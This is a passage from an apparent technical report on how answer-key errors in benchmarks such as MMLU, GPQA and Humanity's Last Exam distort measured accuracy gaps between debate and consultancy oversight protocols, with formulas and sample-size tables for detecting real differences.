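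Elasky and colleagues also argue that a broken test does more harm to debate than to consultancy. A critic can truthfully say that a sound solution will fail the test, and only debate rewards anyone for saying so. If they are right, faults in the key subtract directly from debate's lead as well as shrinking it.

### The reading questions from New York

The New York debaters, who had read the stories, rated the answer marked correct in the key after each debate, on a scale from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct). About 10% of the ratings were 3, meaning that the answer was arguable, 1% were 2, and 2% were 1. Michael and colleagues counted an arguable answer as right half the time and so estimated that a perfect judge would match the key about 92.5% of the time. The team had already applied a strict filter to these questions.

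The arguable questions count as unsettled, so u = 10%, and the questions rated 1 or 2 count as having swapped keys, so s = 3%. Then λ = 1 − 0.06 − 0.10 = 0.84. The estimated ceiling gives nearly the same value. A perfect judge is marked wrong on every swapped question and half of the unsettled ones, so the ceiling is 1 − s − u/2, and λ is twice the ceiling minus 1, or 0.85. The two values differ slightly because the published percentages are rounded. Dividing the measured 10 points by either value gives a true gap of just under 12 points. The true accuracies would be about 90% for debate and 79% for consultancy.

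The corrected gap depends only a little on which kinds of error the bad questions contain. If the true answers to the 3% were among the options that the team dropped, λ would be 0.87 and the gap 11.5 points. If every doubtful question had a swapped key, λ would be 0.74 and the gap 13.5 points. All of these gaps lie well inside the confidence interval of 0 to 21 points, so the small number of sessions creates far more uncertainty about the New York result than errors in the key do.

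Even 12 points is probably too high, because the judges' task was to pick the marked option, true or not. The researchers told everyone how the questions were made and what kinds of mistakes to expect, so debaters and judges who thought the marked answer was false could often guess that the writer had intended it. Michael and colleagues say that the debates became judgments about what the writer had in mind, and that the real ceiling may be above 92.5%. If judges recovered the writer's intention as reliably on bad questions as on good ones, λ would be 1 and the measured gap would need no correction.

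Some of the study's other figures support this. If the judges had been guessing on arguable questions and following the truth on wrongly marked ones, those questions would have caused about 12 of the 24 wrong verdicts in human debates. The researchers reviewed all 24 and tagged about 3 as having a bad question and about 2 as depending on slight differences in meaning. The "bad question" tag covers only false presuppositions and plainly wrong answers, so it will have missed some arguable questions, but 5 is still far below 12. The two best judges also matched the key in all 36 debates they judged between them. If accuracy were capped at 92.5%, even perfect judges would do that only about 6% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the two were identified as the best only after the results were known. The true gap on these questions was plausibly between 10 and 12 points, if the measured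 gap was not itself due to luck.

### Audits of other keys

Oversight researchers have moved on to harder questions, whose answer keys are less reliable. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, uses questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. SuperGPQA combines questions from 15 existing collections, including MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The researchers took only the multiple-choice questions without images from Humanity's Last Exam.

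GPQA has held up best. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), 20 expert validators, 17 with a PhD in a relevant field, worked through the 198 questions of its high-quality "Diamond" subset. They disagreed with the question writers on seven (3.5%), and for several of these, one of the original GPQA validators had already expressed doubt. Disagreement between experts does not show that the key is wrong, so the subset's true error rate may be lower than 3.5%. This figure is weak evidence about the rest of GPQA, which passed a looser filter.

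Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each MMLU subject, 5,700 in all, and more than 9% had a fault. The estimate for the whole set is lower, 6.49%, because the subjects differ in size. Paquin and Jain (2026) used that estimate in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* when they checked whether label errors affected their results. The experts did not always agree on whether a question had a fault. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.64 for human sexuality to 1.0 for formal logic.

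The same audit also shows how easily one can overstate the effect of a faulty key. When Gema and colleagues dropped the faulty virology questions, one model moved from 16th place to first. But only 43 questions remained, and the models tied for first, at 93%, had answered one more correctly than the models at 91%.

The worst error rates come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced it, describes a mix of multiple-choice and short-answer questions. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked 321 of the chemistry and biology questions with one of those tools and independent experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the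 other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* attributes the errors to a review process in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check the answers fully. If the contradicted answers were all swapped and the 20% all unsettled, λ in a two-option test would be 0.20.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole set using outside experts, repeated attempts by several leading AI models and a final decision by their own reviewers. They accepted 668 questions as released, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 73% of questions not accepted as released overstates the key error rate, because many corrections changed only the worked explanation, which isn't scored. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on questions where the team had changed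 the question or the answer, and by 10 points on the full set. If accuracy on the other questions didn't change, the changed ones made up roughly 26% of the set. The same calculation gives 24% to 26% for five of the other six models in the comparison and 29% for the sixth.

Experts who re-graded the physics questions for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found that most of the errors were in the benchmark rather than in the models. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy rose from 47% to 79%.

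Machine-checked answers avoid some of these problems and bring others. A logic puzzle with one exact solution leaves little room for a wrong key. Programming tasks use tests instead of a key, and a test can fail good code or pass bad code. The second review of BigCodeBench, the set behind the both-wrong result, used AI models to read debate transcripts alongside each task's specification and tests. The models flagged 57% of the tasks. Their most common complaint, on 552 tasks, was an ambiguous specification. They also reported a faulty test on 358 tasks, and tests so weak that a trivial program could pass on 243. They rated about a quarter of the issues as minor, meaning that the issue might confuse a reader but would not change the verdict. Elasky and colleagues checked these AI judgments against a stronger model on only five transcripts, though the review did find nine of ten faults that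 users had reported publicly. A flagged task can still get the right verdict, so 57% cannot serve as an error rate in the formula.

The table gives the λ that each audit implies for a two-option test. Where the auditors reported only a total for all faults, it gives a range, with one end assuming that every fault is a swapped key and the other that none is.

| Key | Who checked | How | Rate found | Implied λ |
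|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Gema and colleagues, 2024 | 14 experts, 5,700 questions | 6.5% with a fault | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | *FindTheFlaws*, 2025 | 20 expert validators, 198 questions | 3.5% in dispute | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | FutureHouse, reported by Ríos, 2025 | AI literature search and experts, 321 questions | about 30% contradicted by published research | 0.40 to 0.70, lower if the 20% "nuanced" answers are unsettled |
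| Humanity's Last Exam, questions without images | Zhai and colleagues, 2026 | experts, with repeated answers from AI models as a check | about 26% with a corrected question or answer (estimated above) | 0.48 to 0.74 |
| BigCodeBench before cleaning | Elasky and Nakasako, 2026 | faults found during early experiments, 1,140 tasks | 15% broken tests, 18% ambiguous specifications | 0.52 or higher |

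The BigCodeBench figure is a lower limit because a broken test doesn't always give the wrong verdict. It may still fail incorrect code.

Audits probably miss some faults. For *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), an expert reviewed a short list of suspicious questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found 16 invalid ones that an earlier audit had missed. Many of the faulty keys in that set treat percentage growth as linear. Faults also carry over from one set to another. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for questions on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the key, and traced many of the wrong labels they found to older collections. MMLU-Pro was one of the sources, so SuperGPQA may have inherited some of its mistakes. They assumed the GPQA key was right because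 checking it would have required specialists.

Few auditors report how many of the faults they find are wrong answers and how many are unsettled questions, though the split can matter as much as the total. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports it for medical questions, which are not an oversight test but resemble the material in MMLU and SuperGPQA. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked the keys of 612 questions without seeing how other models had answered, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, examined each complaint. Among 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed, 60 complaints survived. Of these, 4 concerned a wrong answer, 2 an outdated answer, 15 a question where another option was equally defensible, and 39 an ambiguous or flawed question. Counting the wrong and outdated answers toward s and the rest toward u gives s = 1.3%, u = 12.1% and λ = 0.85, whereas treating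 every fault as a swapped key would have given λ = 0.73. Clinicians have yet to confirm these judgments. The balance is reversed in Humanity's Last Exam, where Zhai and colleagues classified between about 70% and 97% of the faulty answers as simply incorrect, depending on the subject.

We can also use their scores to check the formula, although they compare AI models rather than oversight protocols. If the faulty questions had added nothing to the gaps between models, correcting them should have widened those gaps by about a third. The strongest and weakest models in their table before the corrections, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, were 20.5 points apart. That gap should have grown to about 28 points, but it shrank to 19.2. The stronger models had already been doing better on the faulty questions, where Gemini 3 Pro matched 19% of the original answers and Grok 4.1 matched 8%. Perhaps many of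 those answers were right and only the wording of the questions needed repair, or perhaps stronger models are better at guessing what a confused question was meant to ask, as the New York judges seem to have been. Either way, the values of λ in the table for Humanity's Last Exam exaggerate the shrinkage.

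## When errors are not random

Stronger models matched more of the faulty answers in Humanity's Last Exam than weaker models did. If the errors were random, the stronger models should have matched fewer, because a model can match a wrong answer only by being wrong. Question writers can make the same mistakes as the people or models who answer the questions, and then the overall error rate no longer determines how much the measured difference between protocols shrinks.

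### The general formula

Dorner and Hardt allow for non-random errors by considering the key's accuracy on two groups of questions. Let B be the share of questions that only the better protocol gets right and W the share that only the worse protocol gets right, so the true gap is Δ = B − W. The key is correct on a share q_b of the first group and a share q_w of the second.

Since a wrong key gives the point to the protocol that answered incorrectly, the better protocol gains q_b − (1 − q_b), or 2q_b − 1, on an average question in B and loses 2q_w − 1 on one in W. Together,

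measured gap = (2q_b − 1)B − (2q_w − 1)W.

If the key is equally accurate on both groups, at 1 − e, this reduces to (1 − 2e)Δ.

The same formula can be written in terms of the wrong keys themselves. Let E_b be the share of all questions that are in B and have a wrong key, and E_w the share that are in W and have a wrong key. Then

measured gap = Δ − 2(E_b − E_w).

The gap shrinks if the answer key is wrong on more questions in B than in W, stays the same if the numbers are equal, and widens if it is wrong on more questions in W.

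Suppose again that the true accuracies are 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy, and that debate is right on about two-thirds of the questions consultancy gets wrong and about 90% of those consultancy gets right. Then B is 17.5%, W is 7.5%, and the two verdicts agree on the other 75%. The table shows the measured gap under four patterns of key error when the true gap is 10 points.

| Where the key errs | q_b | q_w | Only debate matches the key | Only consultancy matches the key | Measured gap |
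|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, on 10% of all questions | 90% | 90% | 16.5% | 8.5% | 8 points |
| On 5% of all questions, all of them discordant | 80% | 80% | 15.5% | 9.5% | 6 points |
| Mostly where only debate is right | 70% | 95% | 12.6% | 12.4% | 0.25 points |
| Mostly where only consultancy is right | 95% | 70% | 18.9% | 6.1% | 12.75 points |

### What would produce each pattern

Clerical slips, such as copying B as C, produce even errors. They don't depend on what the question asks, so they are as common on discordant questions as on other questions.

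Errors in the answer key concentrate on discordant questions if whatever confused the writer also divides the judges. When a story seems to support either answer, the verdict may depend on how the arguments go, and the writer faced the same ambiguity. If one plain sentence answers the question, the writer is unlikely to err and both protocols reach the same verdict. In the table, all 50 wrong entries in a key of 1,000 fall on the 250 discordant questions, so the key is wrong on a fifth of them. The measured gap is then 6 points, whereas random errors at the same 5% rate would give 9. If all 50 fell on questions where the verdicts agree, the gap would still be 10. An audit that reports only a 5% error rate is therefore compatible with any measured gap from 6 to 10 points if the key is equally accurate on B and W, and from 0 to 20 if it is not.

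The measured gap can vanish when the better protocol helps judges avoid a mistake that the key writer made. Suppose a story reports a captain's death early on and reveals near the end that he survived. The key writer overlooked the later passage and marked "he died" as correct. In a debate, the expert defending the other option quotes that passage, the judge chooses the true answer, and the verdict is scored as wrong. In a consultancy where the expert defends the marked answer, the judge hears only about the death and agrees, and the verdict is scored as right. If 30% of the questions that only debate gets right are like this one, a 10-point advantage almost disappears.

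An unassisted judge could have the same effect if it is a language model that saw the answer key during training. It would repeat the key's mistakes from memory, and a good debate would correct those answers and so lower its score. Dorner and Hardt give an equivalent example in which the worse of two classifiers has trained on part of the test set. Elasky and colleagues argue that broken tests harm debate more than consultancy, which in this notation means that q_b is lower than q_w for programming tasks. Researchers want debate to expose the mistakes that a competent person makes, but the better it does so, the more points it loses on questions whose writers made such mistakes.

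Dorner and Hardt show that the better protocol keeps the higher expected score whenever q_b is at least as high as q_w and both are above one half. Otherwise the order can reverse. In the example, with q_w at 95%, debate has the lower expected score once q_b drops below about 69%. When the order reverses, the chance that the better protocol scores higher on the test approaches zero as the number of questions grows.

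Errors on questions that only consultancy gets right widen the measured gap, and this can happen simply because some questions are harder than others. Dorner and Hardt imagine one classifier that is right on everything except the hardest 10% of items and another that guesses. Only the guesser gets some of the hardest items right, and human labels are also least reliable on those items. Suppose the key is 98% accurate on the easier items and 70% accurate on the hardest. The true gap is 40 points and the key's overall error rate is 4.8%, so the random-error formula gives a measured gap of about 36 points. The general formula gives 0.96 × 45 − 0.4 × 5 = 41.2 points.

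Debate could also score higher because of wrong keys if it helped the judge guess which answer the writer intended. If the New York debates did this more than the consultancies, part of debate's measured lead came from matching the writer's mistakes.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two diagnostic tests against an imperfect reference test. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated such comparisons and found that the bias in the difference between the tests was fairly small in realistic conditions. It was strong only if one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's errors and the other's were not, which corresponds to a large difference between q_b and q_w. They also reanalysed studies of two tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. When they stopped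 treating microscopy as a faultless reference, the estimated share of people without the disease who tested negative rose from 78% to 91% for one test and from 82% to 94% for the other, while the difference between the tests stayed at about 3 points.

That result depends on scoring both tests against the same reference. Menten and Lesaffre simulated studies that tended to use a different reference for each test, and found that an analysis treating both references as perfect was badly biased. Comparing a debate score from one benchmark with a consultancy score from another risks the same bias.

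### Whether key errors gather on hard questions

Paquin and Jain estimated the difficulty of each MMLU question from the answers of 1,000 openly available models. They could match 5,984 questions to the audit by Gema and colleagues, which had flagged 374 of them. The flagged questions were harder on average, at +1.86 compared with −0.10 for the others, on a scale where the standard deviation across all questions is 2.24. Errors were also less common in science and mathematics (4.7% of questions) than in other subjects (7.0%).

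The difference in difficulty does not prove that writers err more on hard questions. A wrong key makes an easy question look hard, because every model that knows the answer is marked wrong. Separating the two explanations would require a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the key.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, which other researchers had relabelled from scratch. By the new labels, 11.1% of the original ones are wrong. That share rises to 28% among the images that one common classifier got wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong. Each time a stricter filter halves the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4.

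A test built from questions that models fail will collect faulty answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models had answered wrongly, and audits have found very high error rates in it. ImageNet-Hard was filtered in a similar way, and Guo estimates that 32% of its ImageNet images have no correct label among the accepted answers.

Human checking after the filter can prevent this. ImageNet-A also started from images that a classifier had got wrong, but people then selected the clear ones. One annotator who checked a sample for Guo without seeing any model's output found that 10% of the labels were wrong (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. The New York team had a comparable safeguard, since every annotator with unlimited time had to choose the marked answer. Such a check removes slips well, but it cannot remove a mistake that all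 the careful readers share with the writer. The errors that remain are therefore probably less random than the ones it removed, and judges may share them too.

Guo's figures can also be used to test whether the errors were random. At least one of the 66 classifiers matched the wrong label on about four-fifths of the wrongly labelled images. If the wrong labels had been random picks from the 999 other categories, the 66 classifiers together could have matched at most about 7% of them. The classifiers had all been trained on ImageNet's own training labels, and had evidently learned many of the labellers' confusions.

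A two-option oversight test is less sensitive to errors of the kind that all 66 classifiers failed on, because these errors occur on questions where both protocols led to the same verdict.

### Rankings before and after correction

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers judged each flagged item that the team checked. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the test sets. The errors were mostly systematic, such as confusion between similar categories.

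Correcting the ImageNet labels left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. On the mislabelled images alone, however, the correction nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that larger models reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes more closely. The original test has few mislabelled images, so this only adds to the larger models' lead. If the share of mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 would have a higher true accuracy than the larger ResNet-50 but would still score lower on the original labels.

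The reversal is probably overstated because the software used ResNet-50's predictions to flag ImageNet labels that looked wrong and to propose replacements. The predictions of other networks in the same family are likely to conflict with the same labels, so those networks had an advantage on the corrected set. ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

Rankings were also stable overall in the recent image audit. When Guo rescored 103 classifiers on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, accepting only categories that human annotators had found in the image, none of the top ten moved more than two places. Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings, was 0.93, so about 96% of pairs kept their order. The best model's accuracy rose by only 1 point, because it gained credit on 26% of its original errors but lost credit on 13% of its original successes, where it had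 matched a category that was not in the image.

These rankings held partly because they covered many models with widely differing scores. An oversight experiment usually compares two protocols a few points apart, and the protocols may prevent different kinds of mistakes. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) come closer to this situation in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. They tested systems that choose which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. They scored each system's answers to 4,861 items against the original key, a corrected key from 2022 and their own newer correction, for which three lexicographers had reviewed the disputed items.

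| System | Original key | 2022 key | 2026 key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

SANDWiCH and ConSeC are older-style systems trained specifically for this task on labelled text. SANDWiCH led GPT-5.5 by 1.2 points on the original key but trailed it by 10.4 on the newest key. Random errors could not have caused this reversal. With random errors, no system can expect to match more than 1 − e of the key, and SANDWiCH matched 86.6%, so e would have been at most about 13% and λ at least 0.73. GPT-5.5's 10.4-point lead would then have been at least 7.6 points on the original key. GPT-5.5 must have been right on many items where the original key was wrong and SANDWiCH agreed with the key.

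The shared mistakes seem to come at least partly from the training text. Philippov and colleagues had modern language models relabel that text, then retrained ConSeC and two other older systems on it without changing their design. Scores rose by several points on tests whose answer keys were unchanged.

They argue that label errors now decide rankings because the best systems score above 90%. For years the leading systems had scored between 79% and 83%, and their mistakes far outnumbered the errors in the key. At 95%, the two are similar in number. According to the formula, if two systems have true accuracies of 96% and 95%, the gap disappears once E_b exceeds E_w by half a percentage point, which is 5 questions in 1,000. In the table, each of the three keys ranks a different one of the three language models first. Philippov and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between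 those models even on the newest key, so the changes in ranking may be mostly chance. Oversight studies will face the same difficulty if judges become accurate enough under every protocol.

The result calls for some caution because Philippov and colleagues sent an item to the lexicographers only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disputed the 2022 key, so they could not correct errors that GPT-5.5 shared with the key. They acknowledge that this selection favours language models. The lexicographers did not know which answer came from which source, but the software highlighted some candidate senses for them. Two facts suggest that the selection does not explain the whole result. Claude Fable 5, which appeared after the selection, gained 3.3 points from the newest corrections, while ConSeC gained 0.7 and SANDWiCH lost 0.9. The 2022 corrections, which did not depend on GPT-5.5, had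 already put GPT-5.5 ahead of SANDWiCH by 5.7 points.

The same bias would affect an oversight study that corrected its key one-sidedly. Suppose the key is 90% accurate everywhere, so that the true 10-point gap is measured as 8 points, and the researchers recheck only the questions where debate's verdict disagrees with the key. They would fix every wrong key that counted against debate but miss those that counted only against consultancy. E_b would fall from 1.75% to zero, E_w would stay at 0.75%, and the measured gap would rise to 11.5 points.

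### Expected shrinkage and the result of one key

Even when errors are random, λ describes an average over all the keys that the same error rate could have produced, but a study uses only one key, with errors on particular questions.

Take 200 questions, of which only debate gets 35 right and only consultancy gets 15 right, and a key with a 10% chance of error on each. On average, 3.5 wrong keys fall on the first group and 1.5 on the second, which cuts debate's lead from 20 questions to 16. In any one key, the numbers might be 5 and 1, giving a lead of 12, or 1 and 3, giving a lead of 24. The binomial distribution gives the chances:

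- The lead shrinks in about 76% of keys.
- It stays at 20 in about 13%.
- It grows in about 11%.

Across all such keys, the lead has a standard deviation of about 4 questions, or 2 points of accuracy, so a typical measured gap lies between 6 and 10 points. The simulation in *BigO(Bench)* measured this kind of scatter.

The scatter matters less as the test grows. With 2,000 questions in the same proportions, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points, and a random 10% error rate would widen the gap for only about one answer key in a thousand. With systematic errors, however, a larger test brings the measured gap closer to the value in the general formula, which may be 0.25 or 12.75 points when the true gap is 10.

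Dividing a measured gap by 1 − 2e is therefore correct only on average, and only for random errors. If the errors in a particular key happened to cancel, a measured gap of 10 points would already be correct, and dividing would inflate it to 12.5.

Repeating an experiment on the same questions does not remove the uncertainty caused by errors in the answer key. New judges and new debates average out random variation in the verdicts, but the wrong answers in the key stay the same. Ten teams that compare debate with consultancy on the same 200 questions could all find a similar gap that is off in the same direction. To reduce this error, they would need different questions or a more accurate key.

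## How many questions are needed to detect a true difference

Researchers can set the number of questions in advance by choosing the smallest true gap they would not want to miss, then calculating how many questions would give them a good chance of detecting it. The usual calculation assumes a perfect answer key, so it gives too few questions when the key has errors. The size of the shortfall depends on the key's error rate and on whether the two protocols are tested on the same questions. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below assume 80% power, a two-sided test at the 5% level, two-option questions and random key errors.

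### Separate questions for each protocol

Suppose that judges answer one set of questions after a debate and another set after a consultancy. Each verdict is right or wrong, and for a protocol with accuracy p the variance of such a result, a measure of its scatter, is p(1 − p). This is largest at 50% and zero at 100%. The number of questions that each protocol needs is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

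The 7.85 is the square of 2.80, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A test at the 5% level counts a measured gap as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall short half the time. The true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the test to detect it 80% of the time. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a more general formula for two AI models that answer the same questions, which reduces to this one when their results are uncorrelated.

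When the answer key has errors, the formula uses the measured accuracies. Random errors shrink the gap by the factor λ, and because the formula divides by the square of the gap, this alone multiplies the number of questions needed by 1/λ². The errors also pull both accuracies towards 50%, which raises the variance. The table shows both effects for true accuracies of 84% and 74%.

| Key error rate | Measured accuracies | Increase from the smaller gap | Increase from the higher variance | Questions per protocol |
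|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.0% and 74.0% | none | none | 257 |
| 5% | 80.6% and 71.6% | × 1.23 | × 1.10 | 349 |
| 10% | 77.2% and 69.2% | × 1.56 | × 1.19 | 478 |
| 20% | 70.4% and 64.4% | × 2.78 | × 1.34 | 955 |

With four-option questions and evenly spread errors, the required numbers fall to 331, 420 and 664 at the same three error rates. Detecting a smaller true difference takes far more questions. To tell 84% from 79%, each protocol needs 943 questions with a perfect key and 1,826 if 10% of the key's answers are wrong.

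If the true accuracies are 84% and 74%, a study the size of the New York one, with 154 debates and 96 consultancies, has a power of about 46% when the answer key is perfect. At e = 7.5%, which matches the estimated ceiling of 92.5% for the New York key, the measured gap averages 8.5 points, with a standard error of 5.7. Power falls to about 32%, so the study would miss a real 10-point advantage about two times out of three.

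The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study has a given chance, here 80%, of detecting. If consultancy's true accuracy is 74%, a study with these numbers of sessions has a minimum detectable debate advantage of about 14.5 points when the answer key is perfect and about 18 points when 7.5% of it is wrong.

If the measured accuracies of 84% and 74% already reflect errors in the answer key, the true accuracies are about 90% and 78%, and a perfect key would have raised the study's power from 46% to 68%.

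A study can be too small even if its p-value is just below 0.05. In Kotawala's example, two language models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. One version of the standard test gave p = 0.049 and another gave p = 0.054. The test set had only about half the questions needed for 80% power to detect a gap of that size, because a result with a z-score of 1.96 has (1.96/2.80)² ≈ 0.49 of the required number.

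### How many noisy questions equal one clean question

For a single accuracy, the exchange rate between noisy and clean questions that Lam and Stork studied follows from the variances. Correcting a measured accuracy for key errors means dividing by λ, which divides the variance by λ², so one clean question is worth

a′(1 − a′) / [λ²a(1 − a)]

noisy ones, where a is true accuracy and a′ measured accuracy. With 10% key errors, the count is 1.7 for a judge with 74% true accuracy and 2.0 for one with 84%. It rises to 4 at 95% and to 15 at 99%. A very accurate judge makes few mistakes, so the key's mistakes account for nearly all of the scatter in the score.

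Errors in the answer key also greatly increase the number of questions needed to compare two very accurate protocols on separate questions. To tell 99% from 95%, each protocol needs 282 questions with a perfect key and 1,662 with a key that has 10% errors, almost six times as many. Telling 84% from 74% takes only 1.9 times as many. This matters for oversight research because better experts and judges will raise accuracies while the keys stay the same. Testing both protocols on the same questions avoids most of the problem.

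### The same questions under both protocols

An AI judge can decide the same question under each protocol without remembering the first attempt. Human judges would remember it, so a study has to give the question to different people under each protocol. Either way, researchers can compare the two verdicts on each question.

Each question has a gap indicator of +1, −1 or 0, as in Dorner and Hardt's derivation, and the average of these values is λΔ. If ψ is the discordant share, the average of their squares is ψ whatever the key error rate, because a key error on a two-option question changes which protocol gets the credit but not whether the verdicts differ. The variance per question is therefore ψ − λ²Δ², and the study needs

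N = 7.85 × (ψ − λ²Δ²) / (λΔ)²

questions in total, each of them judged under both protocols.

The standard test for this design is McNemar's, which compares b, the number of questions on which only debate matches the key, with c, the number on which only consultancy does. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains that the null hypothesis is that these two outcomes are equally likely. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

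In the earlier example of 200 questions, where only debate is right on 35 and only consultancy on 15, the statistic with a perfect key is 20²/50 = 8.0 and p is about 0.005. With 10% random errors, debate's expected lead falls from 20 to 16, which gives a statistic of 5.1 and p of about 0.02. At 20%, the expected lead is 12, the statistic is 2.9 and p is about 0.09. The denominator stays at 50, so debate needs a lead of at least 14 for a significant result at any of these error rates.

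Random errors in the answer key don't make false alarms more likely, because when two protocols are equally accurate, the measured difference between them is still zero on average. *Binary Classifier Evaluation Without Ground Truth* relies on a similar property. It uses a generalized McNemar's test to rank two classifiers against a reference that only has to be better than random.

The next table gives the number of questions needed to detect a 10-point gap between true accuracies of 84% and 74%. The two protocols' verdicts differ on 34% of questions if their successes are unrelated, and on fewer if the same questions tend to be hard under both.

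| Key error rate | Separate questions, per protocol | Shared, ψ = 34% | Shared, ψ = 25% | Shared, ψ = 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 257 | 257 | 189 | 103 |
| 5% | 349 | 319 | 235 | 128 |
| 10% | 478 | 406 | 299 | 164 |
| 20% | 955 | 727 | 538 | 298 |

The separate design also needs two sets of questions, so at e = 10% it takes 956 questions in total, while a shared design with ψ = 25% takes 299. Part of this saving arises because key errors on questions where the verdicts agree no longer add to the scatter. This reduces the need from 478 questions per protocol to 406 shared questions even when the protocols' successes are unrelated. The saving is much larger for the protocols with true accuracies of 99% and 95%. If their verdicts differ on 5% of questions, a shared set needs 238 questions with a perfect key and 376 with 10% errors, while separate sets need 1,662 per protocol with 10%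 errors.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that, for pairs of language models, the power of McNemar's test grows with the number of questions, the size of the gap and how often the two models have the same outcome. Kotawala measured how much this agreement reduces the number of questions needed. In 40 comparisons between openly available models, each on one of four standard tests, the unpaired calculation needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. The factor in the table at ψ = 25% is 1.36. It might be higher in a study with one AI judge, since the same model reads the question each time, and lower in a study with human judges, because differences between people add to the discordant share.

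Kotawala also checked the formula on real data. For three pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points, he drew 1,000 samples of the size the formula gave and ran McNemar's test on each. Between 80% and 83% of the tests were significant, close to the target of 80%. In separate simulations with 500 questions, an exact version of the test, which some researchers prefer for small counts, had a median power of 76%. A team using the exact test would need about 10% more questions than the table lists.

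Researchers who have only a calculator for unpaired samples may multiply its result by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of results, but this can give half the number of questions needed. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the right answer is 1,028 questions. The shortcut gives 515 with three of the five formulas and programs that Kotawala compared, because their output covers the variance of only one of the two models. If the questions had two options and 10% of the key was wrong, the study would need about 1,610 questions, about three times what the shortcut gives.

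Comparing more than two protocols also requires more questions. Debate, consultancy, open consultancy and unassisted judging make six pairs. The simplest way to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each pair at 5%/6. This multiplies the number of questions by about 1.54, so the 299 needed at e = 10% become about 461.

### What the audited keys imply

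The next table shows how many questions are needed at the λ of each audited key, assuming a two-option test, a 10-point gap, and verdicts that differ on 25% of questions.

| Key | λ | Shared questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect key | 1 | 189 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.93 to 0.96 | 206 to 220 |
| MMLU | 0.87 to 0.94 | 215 to 252 |
| New York reading questions | 0.85 | 264 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, questions without images | 0.48 to 0.74 | 351 to 844 |
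| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | 0.40 to 0.70 | 393 to 1,219 |

GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would be enough to detect a 10-point gap if every answer in the key were right, but they are slightly too few at the rate of disputed answers that the auditors found. MMLU has thousands of questions, so errors in its answer key matter much less for detecting a gap. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, but a team that uses only one or two subjects could easily have too few.

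These figures assume that the errors in the answer key are random. If they are not, the measured gap that the errors produce replaces λΔ in the formula. In the earlier example where the wrong keys fell mostly on questions that only debate got right, the 10-point gap shrank to 0.25 points, which would take more than 300,000 questions to detect. When they fell mostly on questions that only consultancy got right, 113 questions would be enough, fewer than with a perfect key.

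### One faulty key or two

Some calculations treat the two scores as independent samples even though both protocols used the same questions and key. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), for example, corrects the gap between two models for noise in the benchmark and then adds the variances of their scores, which is right only for separate samples. In the example with ψ = 25% and e = 10%, adding the variances would raise the calculated requirement from 299 shared questions to 478.

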